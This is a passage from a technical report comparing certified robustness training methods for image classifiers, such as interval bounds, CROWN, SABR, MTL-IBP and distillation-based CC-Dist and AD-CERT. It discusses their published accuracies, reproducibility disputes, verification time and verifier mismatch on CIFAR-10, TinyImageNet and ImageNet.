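| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2% | 66.7% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 34.1% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 22.2% |

With PGPE, CROWN beat intervals in all four settings, which supports the optimisation explanation. At the larger radii, however, it led by less than half a point and was still about three points worse than ordinary interval training. Switching to PGPE lowered the interval results by three to four points, which shows that PGPE is a weaker optimiser. We therefore can't tell from the large-radius results how well CROWN would do with perfect optimisation.

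The second method, randomised gradient smoothing (RGS), averages ordinary gradients at two randomly perturbed sets of weights. It only doubles the computation needed for training, and Balauca and colleagues used it on networks with up to 1.25 million weights. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, a five-layer network with 281,000 weights reached 45.4% certified accuracy when trained with intervals, 53.2% with CROWN and 54.9% with CROWN and RGS. On this network, CROWN was well ahead of intervals even without smoothing, which added 1.7 percentage points.

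RGS is also a less direct test of the theory, because averaging gradients ignores jumps in the loss. In the one-ReLU example, the bound's slope near w = 0 is 0 on one side and 1 on the other. The average slope is therefore positive, even though the bound falls sharply as w crosses zero. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS doesn't recover the smoothed gradient when the loss has jumps, so its gains may come partly from something else.

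At radius 8/255, the same architecture reached 29.1% certified accuracy with intervals and only 25.3% with CROWN and RGS. Starting from the interval-trained weights raised the CROWN and RGS result to 29.3%. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the same procedure raised certified accuracy from 87.7% to 88.7%. This fits the idea that large radii need the pressure of interval training first, and that tight bounds can then refine the result. But the refined networks also had more training, and they weren't compared with an interval-trained network given the same extra training.

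### Whether tight bounds could replace intervals

At small radii, tight bounds can train better networks than interval bounds on the same architecture, though the gain is smaller over newer interval-based methods. On the 1.25-million-weight network at 2/255, CROWN with RGS reached 59.3% certified accuracy, compared with 56.4% for MTL-IBP, which combines intervals with an attack. Its standard accuracy was also two points higher.

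The main obstacle to using tight bounds on larger networks is the computing time they require. Interval training of the 281,000-weight network on CIFAR-10 took one hour on one GPU, and MTL-IBP took just over three. CROWN with RGS took 2.2 GPU-hours per epoch, or about 350 over 160 epochs. Balauca and colleagues estimate that PGPE would have needed about 48 GPU-hours per epoch.

They could not train a CNN7 this way because the CROWN bounds took too much computation even before smoothing. MTL-IBP on a CNN7 with 17.2 million weights reached 63.2%, about four points more than their best result on the smaller network. For now, training a larger network with bounds that are quick to compute is the better use of computation.

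A way of computing tight bounds that takes less computation could change this at small radii. At large radii, no evidence yet shows that tight bounds could replace intervals, even on small networks. The leading methods in 2026 still rely on intervals, according to both De Palma and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, and combine them with attacks to reduce the loss of accuracy.

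## How much accuracy is regained by combining attacks with bounds?

At radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a CNN7 trained on interval bounds has about 21 points less standard accuracy than an adversarially trained one. The leading methods train on a loss between the attack loss and the interval loss, and they regain about two-thirds of those points while also raising certified accuracy. At 8/255 they regain much less.

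### Leaving part of the proof to the verifier

The interval loss stays high until interval bounds alone can prove the network robust. This is stricter than necessary, because a branch-and-bound verifier checks the network after training and can prove much more than intervals can. Training only has to make the network simple enough for that verifier to finish in time. Mixing in an attack loss reduces the penalty for loose bounds, so the network can keep more of the cancelling weights that make interval bounds loose.

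In *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) trained a CNN7 on such a mixture, which they call MTL-IBP. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, fast incomplete verifiers proved it robust on 51.4% of the test images, and branch and bound raised this to 63.2%. The interval-trained CNN7 that Kaulen and colleagues tested did slightly better with an incomplete verifier, at 53.2%, but no verifier could prove more than 57.5% for that network, its accuracy under attack. At 8/255, branch and bound raised the MTL-IBP result only from 34.6% to 35.4%.

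The highest certified accuracies at small radii come from using both certified training and complete verification, so the two are only partly alternatives. Verification took longer than training for AD-CERT, a method from 2026. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, training took about 7 hours and verification took three days. At 8/255, training took over 4 hours and verification about 10 hours.

### Using intervals on part of the problem

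SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, computes intervals over a small box inside the ball:

1. Run an attack such as PGD to find an image x_adv with a high loss.
2. Choose a number λ between 0 and 1, and move x_adv to the nearest point within (1 − λ)ε of the original image.
3. Compute interval bounds over the box of radius λε around that point, and use the resulting margins in the loss.

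Suppose a colour value is 100, the radius is 2 steps and the attack raises the value to 102. The full ball runs from 98 to 102. With λ = 0.1, the small box runs from 101.6 to 102, so its intervals start out a tenth as wide. The loss equals the attack loss when λ is 0 and the interval loss when λ is 1.

TAPS, also from 2023, divides the network instead of the ball. It uses intervals for the first layers to get a box of possible values at an intermediate layer. An attack then searches that box for values that make the remaining layers misclassify the input. Intervals overestimate the worst case and attacks underestimate it, so the two errors partly cancel. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's small box.

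With a single-step attack, SABR and MTL-IBP take about three times as long per training step as ordinary training. TAPS needs more computation because it runs a separate attack for each class. On TinyImageNet, it would have to attack the later layers 200 times for each batch of images.

### Mixing margins or losses

De Palma and colleagues showed that simpler mixtures work just as well. Each of their methods runs an attack and computes interval bounds over the whole ball, then combines the results using a weight α between 0 and 1. They differ in what they combine:

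- CC-IBP mixes the margins: loss of [ (1 − α) × attack margins + α × interval margins ].
- MTL-IBP mixes the losses: (1 − α) × attack loss + α × interval loss.
- Exp-IBP multiplies powers of the losses: (attack loss)^(1 − α) × (interval loss)^α.

In the earlier cat-and-dog example, the attack found a margin of 0.4, which gives a loss of 0.51. Suppose the lower bound of −0.9, with a loss of 1.24, came from intervals. With α = 0.5, CC-IBP averages the two margins to −0.25, for a loss of 0.83. MTL-IBP gives 0.88 and Exp-IBP gives 0.80.

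De Palma and colleagues call a family of losses expressive if it equals the attack loss at α = 0 and the interval loss at α = 1, stays between the two for every α in between, and rises continuously with α. Their three mixtures are expressive, and so is SABR, with λ in the role of α. TAPS cannot be adjusted continuously in this way, because the point where it divides the network can only move by whole layers.

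These mixtures aren't guaranteed upper bounds on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss doesn't prove robustness. Only verification after training can do that. With α = 0.1, CC-IBP's mixed margin in the example is 0.27, which looks safe, but the true minimum margin could be anywhere between −0.9 and 0.4.

### How much weight the bounds need

The best α depends strongly on the radius. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, De Palma and colleagues got the best balance of standard and certified accuracy with α around 0.5 for all three mixtures. At 2/255, the best value was around 0.01 for CC-IBP and between 0.001 and 0.01 for MTL-IBP.

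Such a small weight can still have a large effect because interval bounds are extremely loose on networks that haven't been trained to tighten them. If the interval margin in the example were −90, the interval loss would be about 90. With α = 0.01, MTL-IBP's loss would then be 1.41, mostly from the interval term, while Exp-IBP's would be only 0.54. This difference helps explain why Exp-IBP needs a larger α, around 0.1 at 2/255.

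Standard accuracy falls steadily as α, the weight on the bounds, increases. Certified accuracy under branch and bound often rises at first, because the verifier runs out of time less often, and then falls as the network makes more mistakes. The best α therefore also depends on the verifier, and a weaker verifier needs a larger α.

De Palma and colleagues found that mixtures closer to the true worst-case loss didn't reliably produce better networks. On CIFAR-10 images held out from training, they ran branch and bound for 15 seconds per rival class to get a tight upper bound on the worst-case loss, then compared this bound with the training loss for several values of α. At 2/255, the best networks had training losses above the branch-and-bound value on average, and at 8/255 they had losses below it. The benefit of mixing seems to come more from adjusting how strongly training tightens the bounds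 than from estimating the worst case accurately.

The exact formula also seems to matter less than tuning. SABR originally reached 20.5% certified accuracy on TinyImageNet. When De Palma and colleagues tuned it themselves, it reached 25.9%, close to the 26.1% to 26.4% they got with their own three mixtures.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Two methods from 2026 add distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. The teacher is an adversarially trained CNN7, which is accurate but almost impossible to verify. The student has the same architecture and also trains on interval bounds, so that a verifier can check it.

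CC-Dist, which De Palma introduced, matches features, meaning the activations that feed into the network's last layer. Let tⱼ be the teacher's value for feature j on the unperturbed image. For the student, CC-Dist computes the feature's value on an attacked image and its interval over the ball. It then mixes the attacked value with each end of the interval, using the same α as CC-IBP, to get a lower value aⱼ and an upper value bⱼ. The loss is

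CC-IBP loss + β × the sum over all features of max( (aⱼ − tⱼ)², (bⱼ − tⱼ)² ),

where β is 5 divided by the number of features.

Suppose the teacher's value is 1, the student's value under attack is 0.8 and the student's interval runs from 0 to 5. With α = 0.01, the setting for radius 2/255, the mixed values are 0.79 and 0.84, and the penalty is 0.04. With α = 0.5, the setting for radius 8/255, the mixed values are 0.4 and 2.9, and the penalty is 3.61. So the student mainly learns to reproduce the teacher's features under attack at the small radius, and to keep its intervals narrow at the large one.

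De Palma trained CC-Dist and plain CC-IBP six times each with the same code. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, distillation raised average standard accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and certified accuracy from 63.5% to 64.4%. On ImageNet scaled down to 64 × 64 pixels, it raised standard accuracy from 26.4% to 28.6% and certified accuracy from 13.6% to 14.1%. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, standard accuracy rose by one point, but the change in certified accuracy was well within the variation between runs.

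AD-CERT, the method in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, matches the teacher's output probabilities instead. If the teacher gives class i the probability pᵢ on the unperturbed image, and the student gives it qᵢ on an attacked image, the loss is

(1 − α) × Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) + α × interval loss.

The first term has the same gradient as ordinary adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities as labels. If the teacher gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 20%, the term is smallest when the student's margin is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. The usual attack loss keeps falling as the margin grows. AD-CERT's developers suggest that a finite target margin makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with bounds.

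The student has to be trained on attacked images to become robust. Without the interval term, a student that matched its teacher only on unperturbed images had 30.7% accuracy against AutoAttack at 2/255, compared with the teacher's 72.4%. A student that matched the teacher's probabilities on attacked images reached 73.6%.

It is less clear how robust the teacher has to be. De Palma found that ordinarily trained teachers gave worse results with CC-Dist. With AD-CERT at 8/255, an ordinary teacher gave 35.4% certified accuracy and a robust one 35.8%, while CC-IBP without a teacher gave 34.8%. Part of AD-CERT's gain may therefore come from the softer labels rather than the teacher's robustness.

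AD-CERT isn't expressive in the strict sense, because at α = 0 its loss reduces to the distillation loss instead of the attack loss. Its results suggest that a method doesn't have to meet the strict definition to perform well, though AD-CERT still has a weight that adjusts how strongly training tightens the bounds.

### Published accuracies

The table shows the standard accuracy followed by the certified accuracy of CNN7 networks. The first three rows come from *CTBENCH*, which retrained earlier methods under the same conditions, and the last two come from the papers that introduced the methods.

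| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.5% / 56.0% | 48.5% / 35.3% | 26.8% / 19.8% |
| SABR | 77.9% / 63.6% | 52.7% / 35.3% | 30.6% / 21.0% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.8% / 64.4% | 54.3% / 35.4% | 36.0% / 27.7% |
| CC-Dist | 81.6% / 64.6% | 55.1% / 35.5% | 43.8% / 27.9% |
| AD-CERT | 79.2% / 65.1% | 53.7% / 35.8% | 40.1% / 28.2% |

Adversarial training with PGD reached standard accuracies of 88.7%, 78.7% and 46.8% on the same three benchmarks. CC-Dist closes about 66% of the gap between IBP and adversarial training at 2/255, 85% on TinyImageNet and 22% at 8/255. It also raises certified accuracy by more than eight points at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet. At 8/255, the five methods differ by about half a point in certified accuracy, and SortNet, which has a different architecture, outperforms them all at 40.4%.

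### The disputed result for CC-Dist

The 64.6% for CC-Dist at 2/255 comes from De Palma's first training run, and the average over six runs was 64.4%. AD-CERT's developers got only 59.8% when they reimplemented CC-Dist, a difference much larger than the variation between De Palma's runs. On TinyImageNet, their version reached 23.6%, compared with 27.9% in the original.

The reimplemented network had 81.0% standard accuracy and 70.0% accuracy against AutoAttack, both about the same as De Palma's networks. But the verifier could prove robustness for fewer images, with a practical completeness of about 85%, compared with 91% for De Palma's networks.

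The reimplementation used a different teacher and AD-CERT's training settings. At 2/255, the two most important settings, α and the strength of regularisation, were the same as De Palma's, so the AD-CERT paper considers the teacher the main remaining difference. It tested CC-Dist with four teachers at 8/255, and certified accuracy varied by only about one point, but this doesn't show how much the teacher matters at 2/255. The verification software and time limits also differed, which could explain part of the gap.

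Both figures can be correct because a certified accuracy counts proofs about a particular network. De Palma's result shows that CC-Dist can produce a network with 64.6% certified accuracy, and the reimplementation shows that it doesn't do so under every reasonable setup. The reimplementation may also overstate AD-CERT's lead. With the same teacher and settings, AD-CERT was 5.4 points ahead in certified accuracy at 2/255, but it was only half a point ahead of De Palma's result, and its standard accuracy was more than two points lower. The AD-CERT paper acknowledges that further tuning of CC-Dist could narrow the gap.

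### Old methods with new settings

Papers often compare a carefully tuned new method with published figures for older ones, which may have had less tuning, different verifiers or shorter time limits. Researchers have tried to correct for this in two re-evaluations.

In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues reimplemented six certified training methods in one library and tuned each of them. They also corrected errors in how earlier code computed the means and variances for batch normalisation. Some of that code recalculated these statistics between the attack and the training step, so the attack was in effect aimed at a slightly different network. Other code split large batches to save memory and then used the statistics of each small piece.

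With these changes, IBP's certified accuracy at 2/255 rose from 52.9% to 56.0%. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the best newer method had appeared to leave about 8% fewer images uncertified than IBP, but this advantage shrank to about 2.5%. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, five of the six methods were within 0.3 points of each other, and CROWN-IBP was lower. MTL-IBP had the highest certified accuracy on all three colour benchmarks, with STAPS second and SABR third at 2/255. TAPS was narrowly ahead on both MNIST benchmarks.

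The methods also tend to fail on the same images. At radius 0.3 on MNIST, 452 of the 10,000 test images could not be certified for any of the six networks. If the networks failed independently, the expected number would be close to zero. This suggests that some images are hard for interval-based training, whichever mixture it uses.

Kaulen and colleagues tuned the methods more extensively, using an automatic search. They tried 300 combinations of settings for each method and benchmark, varying many settings that earlier papers had left fixed. The table compares the figures from earlier papers with those for one of the networks found in this search, again with standard accuracy first.

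| Benchmark | Method | Earlier paper | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 66.8% / 52.9% | 71.4% / 55.5% |
| | SABR | 79.2% / 62.8% | 82.0% / 64.1% |
| | MTL-IBP | 80.1% / 63.2% | 79.9% / 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.9% / 35.0% | 52.6% / 35.1% |
| | SABR | 52.4% / 35.1% | 54.9% / 35.0% |
| | MTL-IBP | 53.4% / 35.4% | 54.2% / 35.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.9% / 17.9% | 34.2% / 20.8% |
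| | SABR | 28.9% / 20.5% | 40.6% / 28.9% |
| | MTL-IBP | 37.6% / 26.1% | 39.8% / 30.7% |

At 8/255, most of the apparent progress since IBP disappears when IBP is retuned. The retuned network is less than two points behind MTL-IBP in standard accuracy and nearly matches it in certified accuracy. Measured from this stronger baseline, CC-Dist regains only about 10% of the gap to adversarial training. At the smaller radii, the newer methods keep a clear lead because tuning improved them too. CC-Dist regains about 59% of the gap at 2/255 and 76% on TinyImageNet.

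The retuned networks' results also make it less clear how much distillation adds. At 2/255, SABR without a teacher comes within half a point of CC-Dist on both standard and certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP has about 2.5 points more certified accuracy than AD-CERT and almost the same standard accuracy, though CC-Dist's standard accuracy is still four points higher. Kaulen and colleagues didn't test either distillation method, and the same amount of tuning might improve those too.

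Much of the improvement came from settings that researchers had treated as minor. IBP did better when training gave more weight to the ordinary loss and introduced the bounds more slowly. MTL-IBP's gains on TinyImageNet came mainly from a smaller α and different radii for the bounds and the attack.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Comparing one standard and one certified accuracy per method often doesn't show which method is better. At 2/255, CC-Dist has higher standard accuracy than AD-CERT but lower certified accuracy. Changing α could probably move each method's result towards the other's, so the published results partly reflect which accuracy the researchers preferred.

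Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared the methods' trade-off curves (Pareto fronts). A network is on a method's curve if no other network found for that method is at least as good on both accuracies and better on one. A method whose curve lies above another's everywhere is better whatever balance a user wants between the two accuracies. If the curves cross, the choice depends on the use.

The methods' curves cross. On TinyImageNet, SABR is better for high standard accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy, and the same pattern appears more weakly on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. At 8/255, all four methods compared contribute to the best combined curve. IBP and CROWN-IBP provide its points with higher standard accuracy, which a ranking by certified accuracy alone would leave out.

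Changing only α isn't always enough to find a method's best curve. Kaulen and colleagues tried 20 values of α with the published MTL-IBP settings and compared the results using a fast verifier. At 2/255, tuning all the settings together produced some better networks than changing α alone.

Complete verification of every network on a curve takes a lot of computing time. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, it took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and left the same networks on the curve. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should focus on networks that are quick to verify rather than use ever longer time limits to verify a few more images.

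### Tuning on the test images

Both re-evaluations and both distillation papers used the test images to choose settings, as is common. This makes the reported accuracies somewhat optimistic, because some of the hundreds of combinations will do well on those images partly by chance.

To check how much tuning on the test images matters, Kaulen and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 tuning with a fifth of the training images set aside for choosing the settings. At 2/255, every curve was worse than its counterpart tuned on the test images, and at 8/255 almost all were. If the final networks also trained on fewer images, that could explain part of the drop. The result still weakens the comparison between the retuned methods and CC-Dist or AD-CERT, because a search over 300 combinations can benefit more from chance than the lighter tuning in the distillation papers.

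Random variation between training runs adds to the problem. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the networks on their curves with three random seeds, some did worse than networks they had previously matched or beaten. The researchers treat differences of up to half a point as too small to count, and AD-CERT's average lead in certified accuracy over the best earlier ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet was 0.37 points.

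## How much of a network's robustness can be proved after each kind of training?

On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, certified accuracy differs by about sixty points between certified and adversarial training, but only by a point or two among the leading certified training methods. The two distillation papers of 2026 measured the larger gap almost as a by-product, because each certified student had an adversarially trained teacher with the same CNN7 architecture.

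### The same architecture trained both ways

De Palma ran a branch-and-bound verifier on four teacher-student pairs, with up to 600 seconds per image. Verifying the teachers takes so much computing time that the comparison covers only the first 500 images of each test set. In the table, certified accuracy is for those 500 images, while standard accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack are for the full test sets.

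| Test set and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Attack accuracy | Certified accuracy, first 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | teacher | 88.2% | 73.3% | 1.2% |
| | student | 81.6% | 70.7% | 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | teacher | 78.2% | 41.6% | 0.0% |
| | student | 55.1% | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | teacher | 47.2% | 34.2% | 17.4% |
| | student | 43.8% | 32.3% | 32.6% |
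| ImageNet, scaled down, 1/255 | teacher | 40.3% | 25.3% | 0.0% |
| | student | 28.2% | 17.9% | 5.6% |

In every pair, the teacher has higher standard and attack accuracy, but the student can be proved robust on more inputs. The accuracy gap varies a lot between pairs. On TinyImageNet, the student is about three points lower in standard accuracy and two points lower in attack accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the gaps are 23 and five points.

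The difference in verification time is just as large. De Palma estimates that verifying the student on the full CIFAR-10 test set at 2/255 takes about 30 hours. For the teacher, 7,326 images survive AutoAttack, so a full run would take about 51 days if nearly all of them reached the 600-second limit.

The networks in each pair differ in more than the loss function. The teachers trained for 30 or 100 epochs with one optimiser, and the students for 80 to 260 epochs with another. For the TinyImageNet and ImageNet teachers, De Palma also changed the verifier's settings, using a quicker and looser method to bound the neurons before the first split because it worked better on adversarially trained networks. The two CIFAR-10 teachers might have gained a few proofs from the same change. These differences seem very unlikely to explain a gap of 63 points.

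### How much is left unproved after certified training

Practical completeness, which is certified accuracy divided by attack accuracy, only makes sense when both figures cover the same images. On the full test set of 50,000 images, the ImageNet student has a certified accuracy of 14.0% and an attack accuracy of 17.9%, a ratio of 78%. Its certified accuracy on the first 500 images is 5.6%, and dividing that by the attack accuracy on the full set would give a misleading 31%.

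The first 500 ImageNet images are not typical. Certified accuracy on a random sample of that size would usually fall within three points of the full-set figure, but on the first 500 it is eight points lower. On TinyImageNet, it is higher on the first 500 images (32.6%) than on the full set (27.9%). Both test sets contain 50 images per class, so if the images are stored class by class, the first 500 cover only ten classes. On CIFAR-10, the student's two figures differ by at most 0.3 points at both radii.

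*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* reports all the student figures on full test sets, so we can calculate practical completeness directly.

| Test set and radius | Teacher: standard / attack | Student: standard / attack | Student: certified | Student: practical completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.5% / 99.0% | 99.3% / 98.6% | 98.5% | over 99.9% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.4% / 93.8% | 98.9% / 94.6% | 94.0% | 99% |
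| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.7% / 72.4% | 79.2% / 68.4% | 65.1% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.6% / 42.0% | 53.7% / 36.7% | 35.8% | 98% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.8% / 33.2% | 40.1% / 31.1% | 28.2% | 91% |

On MNIST at radius 0.1, attack accuracy and certified accuracy differ by two images out of 10,000, so we know the network's true robust accuracy almost exactly.

Practical completeness is higher on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 than at 2/255, although the network is robust on far fewer images. Training for the larger radius puts much more weight on the interval bounds, so a verifier can quickly decide whether the network is robust on almost any image. For most images, the network either isn't robust or misclassifies them even without a perturbation.

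Learning from a teacher also makes a network slightly harder to verify. In De Palma's averages over six runs, practical completeness on TinyImageNet is 88% for plain CC-IBP and 85% for CC-Dist, which adds distillation. On ImageNet the figures are 81% and 77%, and on CIFAR-10 the drop is less than one percentage point. Certified accuracy rose in all four cases, but attack accuracy rose by more on every benchmark, so the verifier can't confirm all of the resistance to attack that the student gains from the teacher. The estimated verification time on TinyImageNet also rose, from 45 to 77 hours.

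### What a missing proof means

For the CIFAR-10 student at 2/255, true robust accuracy on the test set lies between 64.6% and 70.7%. For its teacher, it lies between about 1% and 73.3%. Verification therefore can't determine whether the teacher is more robust than the student or much less robust.

Results on smaller networks suggest that many of the undecided images are robust. Practical completeness was 92% for the adversarially trained digit network that Wang and colleagues used to test β-CROWN, 33% for Ferrari and colleagues' ResNet8-A, and about 2% for De Palma's CNN7 teacher. The data, radii and time limits all differ, so these figures don't show how practical completeness changes with network size. But they show that adversarial training can produce robustness that a verifier can confirm, at least on small networks. Nothing in them suggests that robustness disappears at the size where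 verifiers begin to fail.

At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the verifier could not prove the teacher robust on any of the 500 images the researchers tried. If those images are typical, 500 is enough to conclude that the teacher's certified accuracy under the same time limit is very probably below 0.6%.

The AD-CERT paper reports that its verifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, proved robustness on none of the first ten images for any of its five teachers. It lists the teachers' certified accuracy as approximately zero, but ten images are too few to support that figure. A teacher with a certified accuracy of 26% would fail on all ten about one time in twenty. The test is even weaker on TinyImageNet, where only a third of the images survive attack, so perhaps three of the ten could have been proved robust at all. The TinyImageNet result is compatible with De Palma's certified accuracy of 17.4%,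 because a teacher with that accuracy would fail on ten random images about 15% of the time.

On MNIST at radius 0.1, ten images are more informative, because nearly all of them survive attack. Liu and colleagues proved robustness on 87.8% of images at this radius for an adversarially trained digit network with 1.9 million parameters. If the CNN7 teacher were equally easy to verify, the chance of failing to prove robustness on all ten images would be less than one in a billion. However, the networks differ in size, and Liu and colleagues trained theirs for a larger radius, which may also have made it easier to verify.

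### The teacher that was partly verifiable

De Palma's TinyImageNet teacher is the exception among the adversarially trained networks. The verifier proved it robust on 87 of the 500 images, a little over half the number it proved for the teacher's student.

The small radius of 1/255 can be at most part of the explanation. Fewer neurons are unstable in a smaller ball, but the verifier proved nothing for the ImageNet teacher at the same radius. The ImageNet images are harder, but that doesn't explain the lack of proofs, because the verifier proved the ImageNet student robust on 28 images. At TinyImageNet's ratio of teacher proofs to student proofs, the ImageNet teacher would have had about 15.

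The TinyImageNet teacher also had stronger ℓ1 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, with a coefficient five times that of the CIFAR-10 teacher at 2/255 and ten times that of the other two. In the first layer, smaller weights narrow a neuron's range just as a smaller radius does. Similarly, when Ferrari and colleagues changed the regularisation of a residual network, the share of undecided images fell sharply.

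The TinyImageNet teacher also trained for 100 epochs instead of 30, and it separates 200 classes instead of ImageNet's 1,000. The experiment doesn't isolate any of these factors. De Palma chose each teacher for the quality of the student it produced, not for how easily a verifier could handle it.

The result still suggests that adversarial training with strong regularisation may come close to interval training in certified accuracy. If the teacher's certified accuracy falls on the full test set as the student's does, it would be about 15%. The interval-trained network of Shi and colleagues reached 17.9% on TinyImageNet, but its standard accuracy was 21 points lower than the teacher's. Newer certified training methods reach a certified accuracy of 28% or more.

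### Whether more time would help

For networks from certified training, the verifier finds most proofs early. Kaulen and colleagues got the same trade-off curves on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 100 seconds per image as with 1,000. At 2/255, the shorter limit cut verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. These are six- to sevenfold reductions, though they describe the saving as more than an order of magnitude. On TinyImageNet, they needed a limit of 250 seconds to keep the same curves.

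The two MTL-IBP totals also imply that a small share of the images took up most of the time. Cutting the limit saves at most 900 seconds per image, so a saving of 1,103 hours means that at least 4,400 images needed more than 100 seconds. At most about 7,500 did, because otherwise the shorter run would have taken longer than 208 hours. These images used at least 93% of the time in the longer run. They make up between 4% and 8% of all the images if the totals cover the ten MTL-IBP networks that Kaulen and colleagues list for this benchmark.

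An unchanged curve means only that any extra proofs gained from the additional time didn't change which networks came out ahead. The experiment also provides little evidence about adversarially trained networks, for which the great majority of images that survive attack are undecided.

Giving branch and bound more time may not help much. If each further level of splitting doubles the number of cases, ten times as much time allows only about three more levels. Measurements on tiny networks also suggest this. Salman and colleagues gave a mixed-integer solver an hour per image on an adversarially trained digit network with just 200 hidden neurons, and it left 18% of the images undecided at radius 0.1.

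Better algorithms have helped more than longer time limits. In Wang and colleagues' tests, β-CROWN with a better splitting rule settled, within the same time limit, most of the questions on which an older verifier had run out of time. A future verifier might therefore prove much more about existing adversarially trained networks, without retraining them, than today's verifiers could in a week.

### Matching the verifier to the training

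Certified accuracy depends on how well the verifier's bounds suit the network, so an incomplete verifier can reverse a ranking of training methods. Kaulen and colleagues retrained CNN7 networks with the published settings of four methods and checked them with CROWN, without splitting. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

| Training | Standard accuracy | Proved by CROWN | Attack accuracy | CROWN proofs as a share of attack accuracy |
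|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN-IBP | 67.3% | 54.0% | 57.8% | 93% |
| IBP | 67.4% | 53.2% | 57.5% | 93% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.0% | 50.1% | 68.8% | 73% |
| SABR | 79.7% | 46.3% | 64.1% | 72% |

The newer training methods are designed for verification with branch and bound, so a verifier that doesn't split cases underestimates how much can be proved for their networks. With CROWN alone, the two older methods give the best results. However, branch and bound proved 63% for the networks in the original MTL-IBP and SABR papers, while attacks show that no verifier could prove more than 58% for either of the older methods' networks.

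The same problem can arise within one method. Kaulen and colleagues compared CROWN's ranking of the ten MTL-IBP networks on the 2/255 curve with a complete verifier's ranking. The rank correlation was only 0.33, where 1 would mean the same order, compared with 0.98 at 8/255. Using a fast verifier to choose a network is therefore much safer at the larger radius, where training has already made the bounds tight.

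*Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki, Sidibomma and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger mismatch on a much smaller scale. It compared two digit classifiers with the same architecture, a single hidden layer of 500 neurons. One was trained on a linear-programming (LP) relaxation and the other on a bound based on semidefinite programming (SDP). At radius 0.1, an LP verifier proved 82% of the images robust for the LP-trained network but only 42% for the SDP-trained one. An SDP verifier, which used a different relaxation from the one in training, proved 88% for both.

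The LP verifier made one network look nearly twice as robust as the other. PGD attacks showed that at most 88% of images were robust for the LP-trained network and at most 90% for the SDP-trained one, so the SDP figures are close to the true values and the two networks are about equally robust.

The SDP relaxation depends less on the training because it doesn't treat each neuron separately. It includes a variable for the product of every pair of inputs and neuron outputs, so it can capture how neurons' outputs vary together, which the triangle relaxation ignores. This takes a lot of computation. Maleki and colleagues report an average of 329 minutes per image on a six-core processor.

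A cascade reduces verification time by running the LP verifier first and passing on only the images it couldn't prove robust. This is sound because a proof from any one sound verifier is enough. The average time fell by 42% on the SDP-trained network and by 82% on the LP-trained one, exactly the shares of images that the LP verifier had proved robust.

In a harder test, the LP verifier proved 14% of the images robust, the SDP verifier proved 22% and the cascade proved 36%. The cascade's share is the sum of the other two, so the SDP verifier must have missed every image that the LP verifier had proved. The SDP bound is tighter in theory, but Maleki and colleagues explain that the solver often failed to converge.

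This is weak evidence about large networks because it covers only two small digit networks and no complete verifier. The reported percentages are also all even, which would fit a sample of only 50 images. It still raises a fair question about De Palma's comparison. With unlimited time, a complete verifier could decide every case however the network was trained, but within 600 seconds it depends on linear bounds similar to those that certified training tightens. Part of the teachers' near-zero certified accuracy may therefore be due to the kind of bounds used.

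Checking this with an SDP verifier isn't feasible at present. The matrix of products has 1,285 rows and columns, or about 1.7 million entries, for the small digit networks. It would have more than 50 billion entries for a CNN7, which has about 230,000 activations.

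## What limits training on bounds as networks and images grow?

TinyImageNet and the scaled-down ImageNet use images of the same size, and De Palma trained for the same radius on both. The certified student's standard accuracy was three points below its teacher's on TinyImageNet and twelve points below on ImageNet, so training on bounds reduced standard accuracy much more on the larger task.

A training method can fail to scale because the bounds take too long to compute, because training doesn't converge, or because the finished network is too inaccurate to be useful. Computing the bounds is rarely the problem for IBP, which needs only about two ordinary passes through the network. De Palma trained CC-Dist on the scaled-down ImageNet in under four days on one GPU. A full-size 224 × 224 image has about 12 times as many pixels. If training time grew in proportion, the same run would take about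 46 days on one GPU, or six days on eight.

IBP also places few demands on the architecture. Gowal and colleagues point out that any activation that never decreases is easy to handle, because applying it to both ends of a range gives the new range. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness and security, only recent work has extended training on bounds to activations other than ReLU. That restriction applies more to linear relaxations, which need suitable lines above and below each activation, than to IBP.

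### Why boxes widen with depth

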